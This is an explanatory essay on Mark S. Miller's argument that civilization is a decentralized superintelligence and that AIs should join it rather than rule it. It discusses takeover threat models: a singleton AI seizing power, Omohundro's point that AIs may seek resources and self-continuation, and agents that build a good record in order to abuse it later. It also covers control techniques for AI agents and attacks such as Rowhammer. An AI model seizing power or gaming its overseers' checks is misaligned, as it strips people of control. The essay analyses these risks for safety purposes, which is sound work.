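# Mark S. Miller's view of civilization as a decentralized superintelligence

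## Who Mark S. Miller is and where the argument comes from

Mark S. Miller is an American computer scientist who works on secure programming. He argues that human civilization is already a superintelligence, meaning a system that solves a far wider range of problems, or far harder ones, than any single human can. Its parts are people, institutions and machines that make requests of one another. In his view it serves human interests imperfectly, but better than any designed replacement would, so new AIs should participate in it rather than rule it.

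Miller seldom makes this argument alone. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), which he wrote with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, is its fullest early statement. The three also wrote the book *Gaming the Future* (2022). Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that supports work on technologies such as nanotechnology and AI. Duettmann is its president, and Miller is a senior fellow there. Several of the ideas go back to papers that Miller wrote in the 1980s with K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology.

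### From hypertext to smart contracts

In an Epicenter podcast interview that Agoric published, Miller traces his politics to 1977, when he was working with Ted Nelson on Xanadu, an early plan for worldwide hypertext publishing. Both men feared that electronic publishing could become a tool of censorship. That year *Scientific American* described uses for RSA, the first public-key encryption algorithm, which lets strangers exchange private messages. Miller and Nelson wrote away for the paper, but it never came because some part of the US security apparatus did not want it released. Miller got a copy at MIT, handled it only with gloves, photocopied it at several shops and mailed the copies anonymously to computer clubs and magazines. The government relented early in 1978. Miller has no particular reason to think his mailing made a difference, but he calls the episode "a really radicalizing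 moment."

Most of his technical work concerns the narrower problem of how parties who do not trust each other can still cooperate. On an ordinary computer, a program usually runs with all the powers of the person who started it, so a game can in principle read that person's tax returns. Object capabilities limit those powers. An object capability is an unforgeable reference that one piece of software must hold in order to use another. A program that holds a reference to only one file can use that file but no others. Miller was the main designer of E, a programming language for software spread over many machines, which has this rule built in. Since 2007 he has also sat on the standards committee for JavaScript, the main language of web pages, where he has worked to make the same style of programming possible.

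He went on from capabilities to smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of an agreement. A buyer might lock up money in one, which would pay the seller on proof of delivery. According to the Foresight Institute's *Mark Miller & Dean Tribble*, Miller and his longtime collaborator Dean Tribble had this idea in the mid-1990s, well before blockchains (records that many computers keep jointly). The two later helped found Agoric, a company that builds tools for smart contracts, with Miller as chief scientist.

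### The scenario Miller reacts to

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how fast the takeoff from human-level AI to AI far beyond it would be. In Peterson and colleagues' simplified summary, a slow takeoff would probably produce many AIs side by side. In a fast one, a single AI would get there first, take over, and pursue its utility function, which is a single ranking of all outcomes that an agent uses to seek the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. Such an AI would be a singleton, one agent that dominates the world and that nothing else can check.

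The outcome then depends entirely on the ranking. In Bostrom's best-known example, people give an AI the apparently harmless goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns most of the matter in the solar system into paperclips, including humans. Nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, so the designers would have to get the goal right beforehand. This is a demanding version of the problem of alignment, the fit between a system's behavior and the wishes of the people it affects. Bostrom calls it "philosophy with a deadline" because the designers would need to settle what humans want, or ought to want, before the technology arrives.

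Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a fast takeoff is both more likely and more dangerous than a slow one, so their case cannot depend on AI arriving gradually.

Miller described his reaction to Bostrom in a conversation with Duettmann at the Foresight Institute's Vision Weekend in 2024, which the institute released as *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024*. He said that reading Bostrom was one of the things that provoked him into starting the work that became *Gaming the Future*, and he gave Bostrom a lot of credit for getting the conversation going. He warned that he would "exaggerate for clarity," since he was reporting his reaction and not necessarily Bostrom's view. In his telling, Bostrom spends much effort on why the alternatives to a singleton are unlikely, and so arrives at "a permanent dictator over all of us that will last forever." Bostrom then asks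 wise philosophers to write the utility function that will make the dictator kind. Miller found this "very totalitarian."

The warning about exaggeration matters because Miller's version treats predicting a takeover, and trying to make it survivable, as the same as wanting one. But he was also describing a choice about where to spend effort, since if the best minds work on perfecting a ruler, fewer of them will work on preventing a takeover.

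He also agrees with Bostrom that superintelligences will have minds very unlike human ones, and that things could go very badly if power ends up in the wrong place. In the Foresight Institute recording, Miller answers that "this is not a new problem." Large institutions consist of people but do not think as a person does, he argues, and until a few hundred years ago most of them were "tools of terrible oppression." He credits the improvement since then to a series of inventions for dividing power and recombining it under rules, including the separation of powers, auditing and double-entry bookkeeping. He wants a multipolar future, in which many powers limit one another and none dominates.

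### Hayek at the post office

Miller's confidence in arrangements that nobody runs comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no one person has all the knowledge a society uses. Farmers and shopkeepers know their own fields and streets, and much of what they know is hard to put into words, so no planning office could collect it all. People therefore plan largely without knowing everyone else's plans. Property rights are part of Hayek's explanation of how these plans avoid wrecking one another, since an owner knows which resources nobody else will touch and can plan around them. Prices are another part. A buyer can learn from a rising price that others want a thing more urgently, without finding out who they are or why.

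Miller, Peterson and Duettmann give an everyday example in the Foresight Institute's *Skim the Manual*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*. A customer hands a package to a post office clerk, gives an address and pays, and the package arrives some days later. The clerk does not know, or need to know, that it holds a birthday present for the customer's father, and the customer knows nothing about the trucks, airplanes, schedules and barcodes used to deliver it. The two need to share only a short routine at the counter.

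The counter is what programmers call an abstraction boundary. It hides why people send things and how those things travel. Either can change without disturbing the other, so the postal service could reroute every flight overnight and customers would go on handing over parcels as before. Each side benefits from the other's knowledge without having to learn it. But such a narrow interaction can also make people miss chances to trade. In a note to the chapter, the clerk is selling the kind of car the customer wants, at a price the customer would gladly pay, but they never find out because the customer is there to ship a package.

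Economists would call the customer the principal, who makes a request, and the delivery service the agent, who acts on it. (An "agent" in this sense need not be an AI.) Both sides want the parcel to arrive, and the three authors themselves say that the obstacle is ignorance. The example does not show what happens when the agent would rather keep the parcel.

Programmers encountered Hayek's problem independently. In early software, any part of a program could alter any piece of data, and as programs grew, one part would change something another part relied on. The remedy was to divide programs into objects, which keep their data private and respond to a fixed set of requests. If an object represents a bank account, for example, other code can request a deposit but can't change the balance directly. The list of requests that a piece of software accepts is its interface, or API, and it serves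 the same purpose as the post-office counter. A programmer writing code on one side needs to know only the list, not how the software on the other side works.

Miller was explaining his enthusiasm for this technique to Drexler when Drexler remarked, according to Agoric's interview, "oh, that's like Hayek's explanation of the utility of property rights." Miller says that remark led to their joint work. In the paper that followed, *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), they took a passage of Hayek's about the law and replaced its references to individuals with "object." The passage still made sense, and they concluded that computer science "has reinvented the notion of property rights."

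Ordinary objects mostly protect programs from one another's accidents. Object capabilities also protect them from deliberate interference, which the post-office story leaves out. Capabilities limit what an agent can access, but the agent may still not want to deliver the parcel, so the protection is only partial.

Miller and Drexler acknowledged where the comparison fails. Programmers can multiply a specialized object almost instantly and cut it back "without human anguish," which no one can do with a human workforce. A computer can also make it impossible to break a rule, while a court can only punish people after they break one. Miller and Drexler asked computer scientists to borrow from economics "at least on a trial basis."

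Advocates of central planning hoped in the 1940s and 1950s that a powerful enough computer could do the planner's job. Miller replied in the Epicenter interview that they imagined a planner with computers facing a market without them. If the traders have computers too, the planner has far more to keep track of. One of his interviewers offered a counterexample from Google, which had used DeepMind's AI to manage energy in its data centers and had cut cooling costs by 40 percent. Miller did not know the system. He guessed that programmers had never written their software to economize on cooling, which left a situation so badly planned "that even a central planner could do better." He said the question is whether the planner has special technology that those subject to it lack. His whole argument depends on the planner having no such advantage. In a fast takeoff, one AI would be far ahead of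 everybody else, and his reply to the planners would no longer apply.

### The texts and their authors

Miller and Drexler began working together in 1983 and published three papers in 1988. The title page of "Markets and Computation" lists Miller at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and Drexler at MIT. According to Agoric's list, Miller's name comes first on that paper and on "Comparative Ecology," and Drexler's on "Incentive Engineering." They took the word "agoric" from *agora*, Greek for a meeting and market place. In their proposed system, storage space and processor time have owners, who charge objects for using them. Each object passes its costs on to the objects it serves, perhaps with a royalty added, until the bill reaches the human user. Miller and Drexler expected such markets to merge with the human economy, and thought that consumers' choices might make the result serve people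 better than anything programmers could plan. The papers already contain much of Miller's later view of civilization, including a thought experiment that measures civilization's intelligence by the problems it can solve.

The 2017 paper used this material to answer Bostrom. Peterson is its first author, and the three wrote it for a colloquium on catastrophic and existential risk at UCLA, so its claims about civilization are joint ones. They write that civilization has no utility function but has a tropism, meaning a tendency to grow in some direction without having a goal, as plants grow towards light. The direction comes from voluntary interactions, which each party is free to refuse. Because people tend to refuse deals that would hurt them, these interactions push the world, imperfectly, towards Pareto-preferred changes. A change is Pareto-preferred if at least one party prefers it and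 no one would rather go without it. The 2017 paper and the overview of *Gaming the Future* describe such changes by who ends up better or worse off, but a later chapter of the book defines the term by what people prefer. The two definitions can give different results, since people sometimes prefer what is bad for them.

Miller presented the thesis under his own name in the Foresight Institute's *Civilization as relevant superintelligence*, a talk dated May 2, 2018 that was released as a 40-minute podcast episode in October 2021. According to the accompanying description in the Foresight Institute's *Mark S. Miller*, nobody yet knows how to align an AI with general intelligence, but people do have experience of aligning organizations.

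*Gaming the Future* followed in 2022 as a free online book by all three. On October 25, 2024, Duettmann posted a revised version on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. She describes it as much simplified and credits Miller, in collaboration with Drexler, with originally working out its key ideas about a future that is better for everyone by their own standards. Its summary makes weaker claims than the Foresight Institute's *Overview* of the 2022 edition, which states that blockchain "makes institutions incorruptible" and smart contracts "democratize the right of contract." The new summary omits the first claim and states only that smart contracts "might" do the second.

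Miller has kept arguing the case in public. The conference site pretalx lists him on a March 2025 panel about good outcomes from decentralized AI, along with Peterson. Later that year he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading proponent of the view that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* lasts four hours, with Peterson as moderator. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty banning the building of superintelligent AI. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Miller opposes such a pause because he thinks it would make a singleton more likely, and he regards a singleton as the greatest danger.

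## In what sense civilization is superintelligent and serves human interests

A civilization could be very good at solving problems and still treat most of its members badly. Bostrom writes, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*, that a society with more collective intelligence is not necessarily better off, or even wiser. So Miller has to show separately that civilization is superintelligent and that it works in people's interests.

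### The box test

The case for calling civilization intelligent rests on a 1988 thought experiment by Miller and Drexler, which Peterson and colleagues quote. Miller and Drexler imagine a box with a window through which someone passes problems, offering a reward for each solution. A box of algae and fish will solve a few problems, such as turning light into chemical energy, and will mostly ignore the reward. A person in the box will solve many more. An industrial civilization, including algae, fish and Bell Labs (whose researchers invented the transistor), will solve "a vastly greater range of problems." They treat that range as a measure of intelligence.

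An ordinary intelligence test works in much the same way, since the examiner marks the answers without looking inside anyone's head. Judging only the answers suits Miller's view because nobody inside the box has to understand the whole solution. In the Foresight Institute's chapter on voluntary cooperation, he and his co-authors illustrate this with Leonard Read's story of the pencil. Thousands of people help make a pencil, from logging to painting. Most never meet, and none could make one alone.

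A network of requests connects these people. Someone who orders pencils online sends a request to a shop's software, which sends one to a warehouse, which sends another to a driver. The parties include people, programs and, increasingly, AIs. The party that receives a request may not be trying to serve the sender's best interests, but Peterson and colleagues think that human institutions have evolved to make most such dealings voluntary and useful to both sides.

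The parties don't need to share a goal, either. The three authors borrow an idea from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described the human mind as a collection of competing urges. A person guided only by hunger would soon die, so hunger has to compete with other urges, such as the wish to avoid pain. If conflict between urges helps a person adapt, then civilization can be intelligent even though its members quarrel.

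Groups also have more ordinary advantages. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that a large accounting firm can do more audits than one accountant, and that teaching someone a method often takes less effort than leaving them to work it out. Teaching probably matters more to a civilization than headcount, because it lets people keep using what others worked out centuries ago.

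### Breadth, speed and quality

The box test doesn't measure speed, and it counts problems regardless of their depth. Bostrom's classification is finer, and *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to his chapter on the subject, summarizes its three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on work that they can divide. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

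Civilization is closest to the collective kind of superintelligence, but it does not meet Bostrom's standard. Leo and Pablo report in *Collective superintelligence* that he requires such a system to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Civilization can't vastly outperform itself. To some extent, Miller and Bostrom use the word "superintelligence" for different comparisons. Miller compares civilization with a single person, while Bostrom compares possible future systems with today's civilization because he wants to know what could overpower it.

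Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, also disagrees on substance, arguing that groups are superhuman only at tasks that split into many parts. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, who would still have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov once beat "the World," a large public team that voted on its moves, at chess.

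AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* adds that no number of people could write an operating system in a minute. It also argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. That example works better against a company than against civilization, because civilization includes Einstein. On a task that needs one exceptional mind, civilization can do about as well as its best member, who also depends on it for food, education and other people's mathematics. This makes civilization only modestly superior to that person, and it still works at human speed.

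Speed matters a lot for safety. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, someone steals chewing gum from the store chain Target. An employee can react at human speed, but any extra intelligence Target has as an organization went into its procedures and incentives, perhaps over months or years. Against an opponent that thought thousands of times faster than people, an institution might be able to rely only on what it had prepared beforehand.

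The benefits of size also have limits. In the discussion below the guide, one reader used four lists of significant advances to estimate that output per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The estimate relies on a rough guess at the number of scientists. Other readers replied that earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and had found each new experiment harder than the last. Neither the estimate nor the replies give reason to expect that a civilization with ten times as many researchers would solve ten times as many problems.

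Peterson and colleagues partly concede this, writing that corporations, industries and states are "limited by human speed on some non-parallelizable tasks," which people can't split up and do side by side. But they reply that these bodies meet enough of the other criteria to count as superintelligent when considering risks. That is reasonable if the point is that a state can do things to people that no individual could, but it is a weaker reason to think that experience with slow institutions will carry over to fast machines.

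They also count the machines as part of civilization. They expect AIs to contribute a growing share of its intelligence as they improve, and eventually more than humans do, but they still consider the relevant superintelligence to be the whole. This is hard to dispute, because a whole can do whatever its parts can. It offers little reassurance for the same reason, since a world in which one AI did nearly all the thinking would easily pass the box test. The authors make this argument only for a slow takeoff, and they accept that in a fast one a single AI could displace civilization altogether.

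### The Yang–Mills proof

Both sides can draw on a result from late 2026. In 1954 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe three of the four fundamental forces. According to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), physicists have used it successfully ever since, using approximations and simulations. But nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory could be built on sound axioms. That proof is the first step in one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

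This was about as close to the box test as real life gets, because a famous problem had been posed, with a reward for solving it. Yet civilization's system of rewards left it to a handful of specialists. Most physicists didn't know enough mathematics and most mathematicians didn't know enough physics, according to 4 gravitons, and the problem looked too hard to build a career on.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The company took it to David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, who assembled a committee of five to check it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but people still have to ask whether it proves the theorem that was announced. At first the formal theorem was slightly too weak to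 show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests.

People who think Miller's definition misses something find it striking that an AI solved a problem experts hadn't solved in decades. The problem was hard partly because it was difficult to divide among people. Someone had to know both the physics and the mathematics, and an AI could combine them without needing a whole career to do it. Its success seems to have come more from the quality and speed of its thinking than from the kind of advantage a larger group would have.

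Miller could answer that the AI built on earlier work by mathematical physicists, who had found axioms for simpler theories and made some progress towards the harder ones. OpenAI also had competition from Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who were using AI tools on the same problem. After the proof was finished, OpenAI still needed other people to say what it had proved. Seen this way, the AI was a new specialist in an old network, and the network could now solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

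Both descriptions are accurate, which suggests that we can't use the box test to choose between them. Under the test, the whole box gets credit for the solution, regardless of who inside did the work. In this case, people supplied the foundations and caught a real fault at the end, but an AI did the part that had stopped everyone else.

### Weyl's version

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, also applies the word "superintelligence" to institutions. He told a Harvard audience on November 19, 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, since they can do things that individuals can't. Like Miller, he wants people to treat AI as an extension of these institutions. He thinks AI systems cut off from people become less useful,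 and also dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable.

Weyl, though, judges intelligence less by whether a system completes a task than by whether it monitors itself and responds to new information. His model is the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock's idea that living things and their environment together form a self-regulating system. A civilization that solved more problems every year while wrecking its climate would do badly by Weyl's standard, even though it would do well in Miller's box.

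They also emphasize different things about knowledge. Miller's post-office counter works because neither side has to know much about the other. Weyl praises *kaizen*, a Japanese approach to manufacturing in which workers learn enough about the wider production process to improve their own part. He also stresses common knowledge, which is what everyone knows that everyone else knows. He thinks censorship in China and divisive social media in the West both damage it, so a society's collective intelligence can decline even while its technology improves. Miller says less about that danger.

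### A tendency without a goal

Miller and his co-authors hold that civilization serves people's interests without trying to do anything. Its billions of members rank outcomes in conflicting ways, and no one has combined their rankings into a single utility function or steers civilization by one. Civilization has only a tropism, a tendency that comes from people accepting offers they like and turning down the others.

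For example, suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each start at 10, where a higher number means a situation the person prefers.

| What happens | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Alice and Bob trade | 13 | 12 | 10 | 35 |
| Alice forces a change on Bob | 30 | 8 | 10 | 48 |
| Alice and Bob trade, polluting Carol's land | 13 | 12 | 6 | 31 |

An ordinary trade between Alice and Bob is Pareto-preferred, because both like the result better and Carol has no reason to object. Neither Alice nor Bob has to care about the total gain, or even know what the other gains.

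The forced change produces the highest total by far, and a planner maximizing the sum would choose it. But it leaves Bob worse off, which gives him a reason to resist. If he sees it coming, he may strike first. Alice may expect that and try to weaken him before he can. The Foresight Institute's chapter calls this a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. The total of 48 in the table doesn't include the losses from that fight.

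Alice has a better option. She gains 20 from the change and Bob loses 2, so she could pay him 3, leaving her with 27 and him with 11. Both would then prefer the change to the starting point. Miller and his co-authors admit that Bob might still refuse, because people compare themselves with their neighbors, and some will reject a deal that benefits them because it benefits someone else far more.

The totals also assume that one point means the same to Alice as to Bob. The authors doubt that anyone could make such comparisons between very different kinds of minds, and without them the last column of the table means nothing. The test for a Pareto-preferred change still works, because it only compares each person's number with their own earlier number. A large part of its appeal to Miller is that it needs no common scale and no agreement about what is good.

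### Carol's land

The polluting trade is harder for the theory to handle. Alice and Bob both agree to it voluntarily, and it raises the total from 30 to 31. But Carol, who was never asked, drops from 10 to 6. Economists call this kind of harm to someone outside the deal an externality. A voluntary trade can therefore fail to be Pareto-preferred, and a long series of such trades could make most people worse off.

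Miller, Peterson and Duettmann have a partial answer. In their chapter, Carol lives in another part of the world, has never heard of Alice and Bob, and trades with Dave. They argue that most human activities have no strong connection with most others, so countless deals can go ahead without interfering with each other. This is true of a great many deals, but much less true of burning coal or releasing a dangerous technology, which may affect nearly everyone. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann acknowledge that pollution still harms people's health and livelihoods.

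Alice and Bob could also fully compensate Carol and still come out ahead, since together they gain 5 and she loses 4. But they have no reason to pay her unless she can stop them. To do that, she needs a right to clean land and a court that will enforce it, and Alice and Bob may not have agreed to either.

Voluntary choices can also leave everyone stuck. The chapter quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on American colleges. Students apply to prestigious ones because employers favor their graduates, employers favor them because the choice is easy to defend, and colleges chase prestige because it attracts students. Nobody gains by changing course alone, even if everyone would prefer a different system. The chapter expresses hope that new institutions will outcompete the old ones. Until then, it argues, people are at least choosing badly among changes that nobody opposes, which is safer than tearing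 institutions down by force.

### Poverty and violence

The book's main evidence that the good trades outweigh the bad ones is the historical fall in extreme poverty. Around 1820, nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day, while in 2015 only about one in ten did. The number of very poor people has also fallen lately, although the population has kept growing. In 1900, only a quarter of American households had running water and six in a hundred children finished high school.

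But in 2024 the World Bank warned that the decline in extreme poverty had nearly stopped. In 2025 it raised its poverty line to $3 a day and estimated that about one person in ten was still below it. This doesn't undo two centuries of improvement, but it counts against the book's description of poverty as "plummeting faster and faster."

The evidence on violence is shakier. Estimates cited in a note say violence killed from under 5 percent to about 60 percent of people in various prehistoric and stateless societies. International violence caused 0.04 percent of the world's deaths in 2007. But the early figures cover all killing, while the modern one leaves out murders and civil wars. Adding those would narrow the gap, though probably not close it.

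A single quiet year is also weak evidence of a lasting decline in violence. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, found that 2022 was the deadliest year for organized violence since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. It counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. The January 2025 version of the Foresight Institute chapter adds "especially more recently" to its remark that the decline in violence has not been perfect.

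The "long peace" is the period since 1945 without a war between major powers on the scale of the world wars. The authors note that Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who study the statistics of rare events, suspect it may only be a gap between such wars, which seem to come about once a century. If great wars struck at random, once a century on average, the chance of 75 years without one would be roughly e to the power of −0.75, or 47 percent. A peace this long is therefore nearly as likely as not even if the world has become no safer.

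### Who deserves the credit

Miller's view of history limits his claim that civilization serves human interests. He thinks most large institutions were oppressive until a few hundred years ago, yet societies before then could already build cathedrals and aqueducts that no individual could have built. So for most of its history, civilization was superintelligent in Miller's sense but served most people badly.

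Trade can't be the whole explanation for the change, because trade is ancient. Miller credits the change to more recent inventions that divide power, which in the Foresight Institute recording include democracy, the rule of law and individual rights. The timing fits, but the great fall in poverty also came with steam engines, vaccines and modern science, and the book's figures can't separate their effects from those of freer exchange.

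The evidence suggests that states deserve much of the credit for reducing violence. Some of the very high death rates in the book's comparison come from societies that had no state. Steven Pinker, whose *The Better Angels of Our Nature* the book relies on, lists a state with a monopoly on force first among the things that made people less violent, though he also includes commerce. A state collects taxes and enforces its laws whether or not each citizen agrees, so the peace in which people trade freely depends partly on compulsion.

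Law also determines whose refusal can block a trade. In a slave market, buyers and sellers trade voluntarily, but the enslaved person, who has the most at stake, has no say. Abolition wasn't Pareto-preferred either, since slaveholders opposed it. Britain bought its slaveholders out with public money in 1833, and the United States fought a civil war. If civilization had made only changes that nobody opposed, some of the oppressive institutions Miller condemns might still exist.

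Exchange and the state can also work together. The authors credit falling sulfur dioxide pollution to "a mix of competition and digitalization," but a 1990 US law also capped power plants' emissions and let the plants trade permits. Congress set a limit that people in Carol's position could not have negotiated, and trading shifted most of the cuts to the plants that could make them most cheaply.

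## Why Miller wants AIs to join civilization, not rule it

Miller's case against a ruling AI begins with how much people disagree. The designers of such a "singleton" would have to write one ranking of outcomes for everybody, and philosophers have argued for thousands of years about what belongs in it. Yudkowsky once suggested aiming for what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster," and were more the people they wished to be, but somebody would still have to decide how to work that out. Peterson and colleagues expect the technology to arrive before these questions are settled, and they think AI researchers are too alike to represent everyone else.

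A less ambitious designer might give the AI a narrow job, such as keeping the peace, and leave people to pursue their own ideas of a good life. Yudkowsky has proposed a roughly similar "Task AI," though he calls building one "insanely difficult." Peterson and colleagues agree, and add that even a limited AI would need part of a theory of what is good. They would rather drop the search for a good ruler. They argue that political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and started asking whether there had to be a single ruler.

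### First strikes

The prospect of a singleton could cause a war before one exists. In *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, the AI chapter of the Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, Miller and his co-authors point out that several countries have nuclear weapons. A government that expects a rival's AI to take over the world has a reason to destroy the project first.

Suppose the government rates the harm of a war at 40 and the harm of permanent subjection at 100. If it is sure an attack would work, attacking is the better choice once it believes the chance of a takeover is above 40 percent. The calculation depends only on what the government believes, so a project that could never have succeeded might still provoke a war. *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a US military journal, also raises the possibility of a catastrophic war between those who have a singleton and those still trying to build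 one.

This is a good reason not to announce plans for a singleton, however kind it would be. The argument matters less if the project is secret or the takeoff is too fast for anyone to react. It could also support the treaty Yudkowsky wants, because a ban that rivals could verify would remove their reason to strike. Miller's worry about a pause may be that a developer who cheated would have no competitors.

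### Small players and divided powers

Miller wants each AI to be "a minority player," as he put it in the 2024 Foresight Institute conversation, surrounded by others with different goals. An AI with one percent of the world's resources would gain little by stealing, since whoever held the other 99 percent could refuse to deal with it or fight back. If it followed the rules, it could get help from all of them. This would hold even if the AI cared about nobody else. Miller and his co-authors even write that in a voluntary, multipolar world "we need not worry about their goal structure."

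An AI with half the world's resources would face a different choice. The three authors accept that the general expectation that parties will deal with each other voluntarily could collapse if one party grew almost as large as the rest of the world combined. Their argument therefore gives AIs a reason to behave while they are relatively small, but it relies on something else to keep them that way.

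The authors cite the US Constitution as evidence that people can build such an arrangement. They regard large institutions as superintelligences, so in their view James Madison was working on an alignment problem. The Constitution gives officials limited powers and sets institutions against one another. A president who wants more power has to get past Congress and the courts. This makes government slower, but the authors consider the tradeoff worthwhile. They call the approach "depessimizing" because the designers tried to avoid the worst outcomes rather than achieve the best one. The Foresight Institute's *Paperclips and Pyramids*, the notes to Miller's talk on misdiagnosing AI risk, adds that dispersing power isn't enough without institutions that structure it well.

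Peterson and colleagues find it extraordinary that the Constitution kept most of its integrity for 150 years. That is generous, since the period included more than seventy years of legal slavery and a civil war. The comparison with AI also has a weakness, because the branches of government consist of people who think at about the same speed and can refuse orders. In a lecture on the website of LawAI, a legal research group, the speaker argues that human limits held back earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI will remove those limits. If so, AI could weaken the arrangement that Miller wants to copy.

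AI companies have not copied it so far. Anthropic has a "constitution" for its model Claude, but as Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* points out, the company itself writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it at any time.

### From one AI to many

Bostrom assumes that people might be able to choose the first dominant AI's goal. Peterson and colleagues reply that people with that much influence over the technology could also stop it from carrying out "a unitary strategic takeover." Those people could then make the technology available to many parties at once, as AIs that serve different ends and don't use force. The paper's central inference assumes that anyone who can choose the AI's goal can also prevent a takeover.

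For one developer and its own AI, "don't seize power" seems easier to teach than "serve human values," so a team that could teach an AI to serve human values could probably also teach it not to seize power. But teaching an AI not to seize power is still an alignment problem. Miller and his co-authors cite Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any advanced AI would want to go on existing and acquire resources, whatever its final goal. An AI that had learned its goal slightly wrong might therefore still have a reason to seize power.

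With several developers, knowing how to give an AI a good goal isn't enough to prevent every takeover. A company can choose how to train its own AI but not how its rivals train theirs, and if it releases its system widely, somebody may remove the restrictions. Preventing every takeover requires cooperation far beyond one laboratory. Conversely, a world with strong enough defenses might stop takeovers even if nobody knew how to give an AI a good goal. Miller's hopes rest mostly on this second possibility, which the inference doesn't establish.

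Releasing many AIs may not produce many independent powers. A thousand owners could each run a copy of the same model, and every copy would share any flaw left by training. Having many different kinds of mind, as Miller asked for in 2024, would help, but a developer with one breakthrough has only one kind to release.

Most of the case for having AIs join civilization applies to a slow takeoff, though Peterson and colleagues think a fast one is more likely. Their slow scenario also assumes a world that has already adopted secure computing. A fast takeoff might leave no time for rivals to catch up or for anyone to replace insecure software. Safety would then depend on whoever was ahead choosing to give up the lead.

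### Six ways to control an agent

Miller also developed a more practical proposal with the economist Bill Tulloh. It starts from the ordinary problem of getting an agent to do what its principal wants. The two collected six techniques from economics and computer science. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a trip could use all of them.

| Technique | What the traveler does | What could still go wrong |
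|---|---|---|
| Select | Chooses an agent with a good record | It may behave differently on a bigger job |
| Inspect | Has someone examine its software | The software may be too complex to understand |
| Allow | Gives it a card with a $2,000 limit and no access to other accounts | It can still waste the $2,000 |
| Explain | Asks for a refundable fare and a hotel near the conference | The traveler may forget to mention something |
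| Reward | Pays a fee only if the trip goes well | A hotel may secretly offer it more |
| Monitor | Checks the bookings and leaves a review | The check may come too late |

The techniques work best together. For example, a spending limit won't stop the agent from choosing a bad hotel that pays it a commission, but the fee makes this less tempting, and the traveler may notice the bad choice when checking the bookings.

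Peterson and colleagues describe the approach as independent of the agent's intelligence, and so suitable for AIs much smarter than people. This is truer of some techniques than others. Techniques that rely on the traveler's judgment get weaker as the agent gets smarter, because a clever agent could make bad bookings look sensible, or build up a good record in order to abuse it later. A spending limit remains effective against smarter agents only if the bank's computers enforce it, so much of Miller's case depends on computer security.

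### Security against a smarter attacker

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program on the machine can use. seL4 is a small kernel that uses object capabilities, and its developers have a computer-checked proof that it enforces its security rules. According to Peterson and colleagues, it also withstood an attack by a red team, a group of experts whose job was to break in.

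If the proof about seL4 is correct and its assumptions hold, no sequence of commands will make the kernel break the rules the proof covers. Even a very clever attacker couldn't find one, just as nobody can find an even prime number larger than 2, because none exists. Humans could therefore build defenses now that would still work against an AI far smarter than themselves.

One assumption is that the hardware behaves as its designers intended. Peterson and colleagues think it likely that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has secretly required chip makers to install trap doors, which no proof about software could reveal. Miller and Yudkowsky also discussed Rowhammer in their debate, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. An attacker can use this to change data that the program has no permission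 to change, even if the software has no bugs.

CHERI, a project led by researchers at Cambridge and SRI International, builds capability-style protection into the processor itself. Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, describes machine-checked proofs about CHERI's instruction set, the list of commands that a processor obeys. Researchers can use such proofs to find errors in the design, but not to check that a factory built the chip as designed. Peterson and colleagues suggest using reprogrammable chips and randomizing the layout of each one, so that a saboteur wouldn't know where to put a trap door. They estimate that this would reduce performance by at least a factor of ten, and in their experience, people rarely adopt security that reduces it by even 3 percent.

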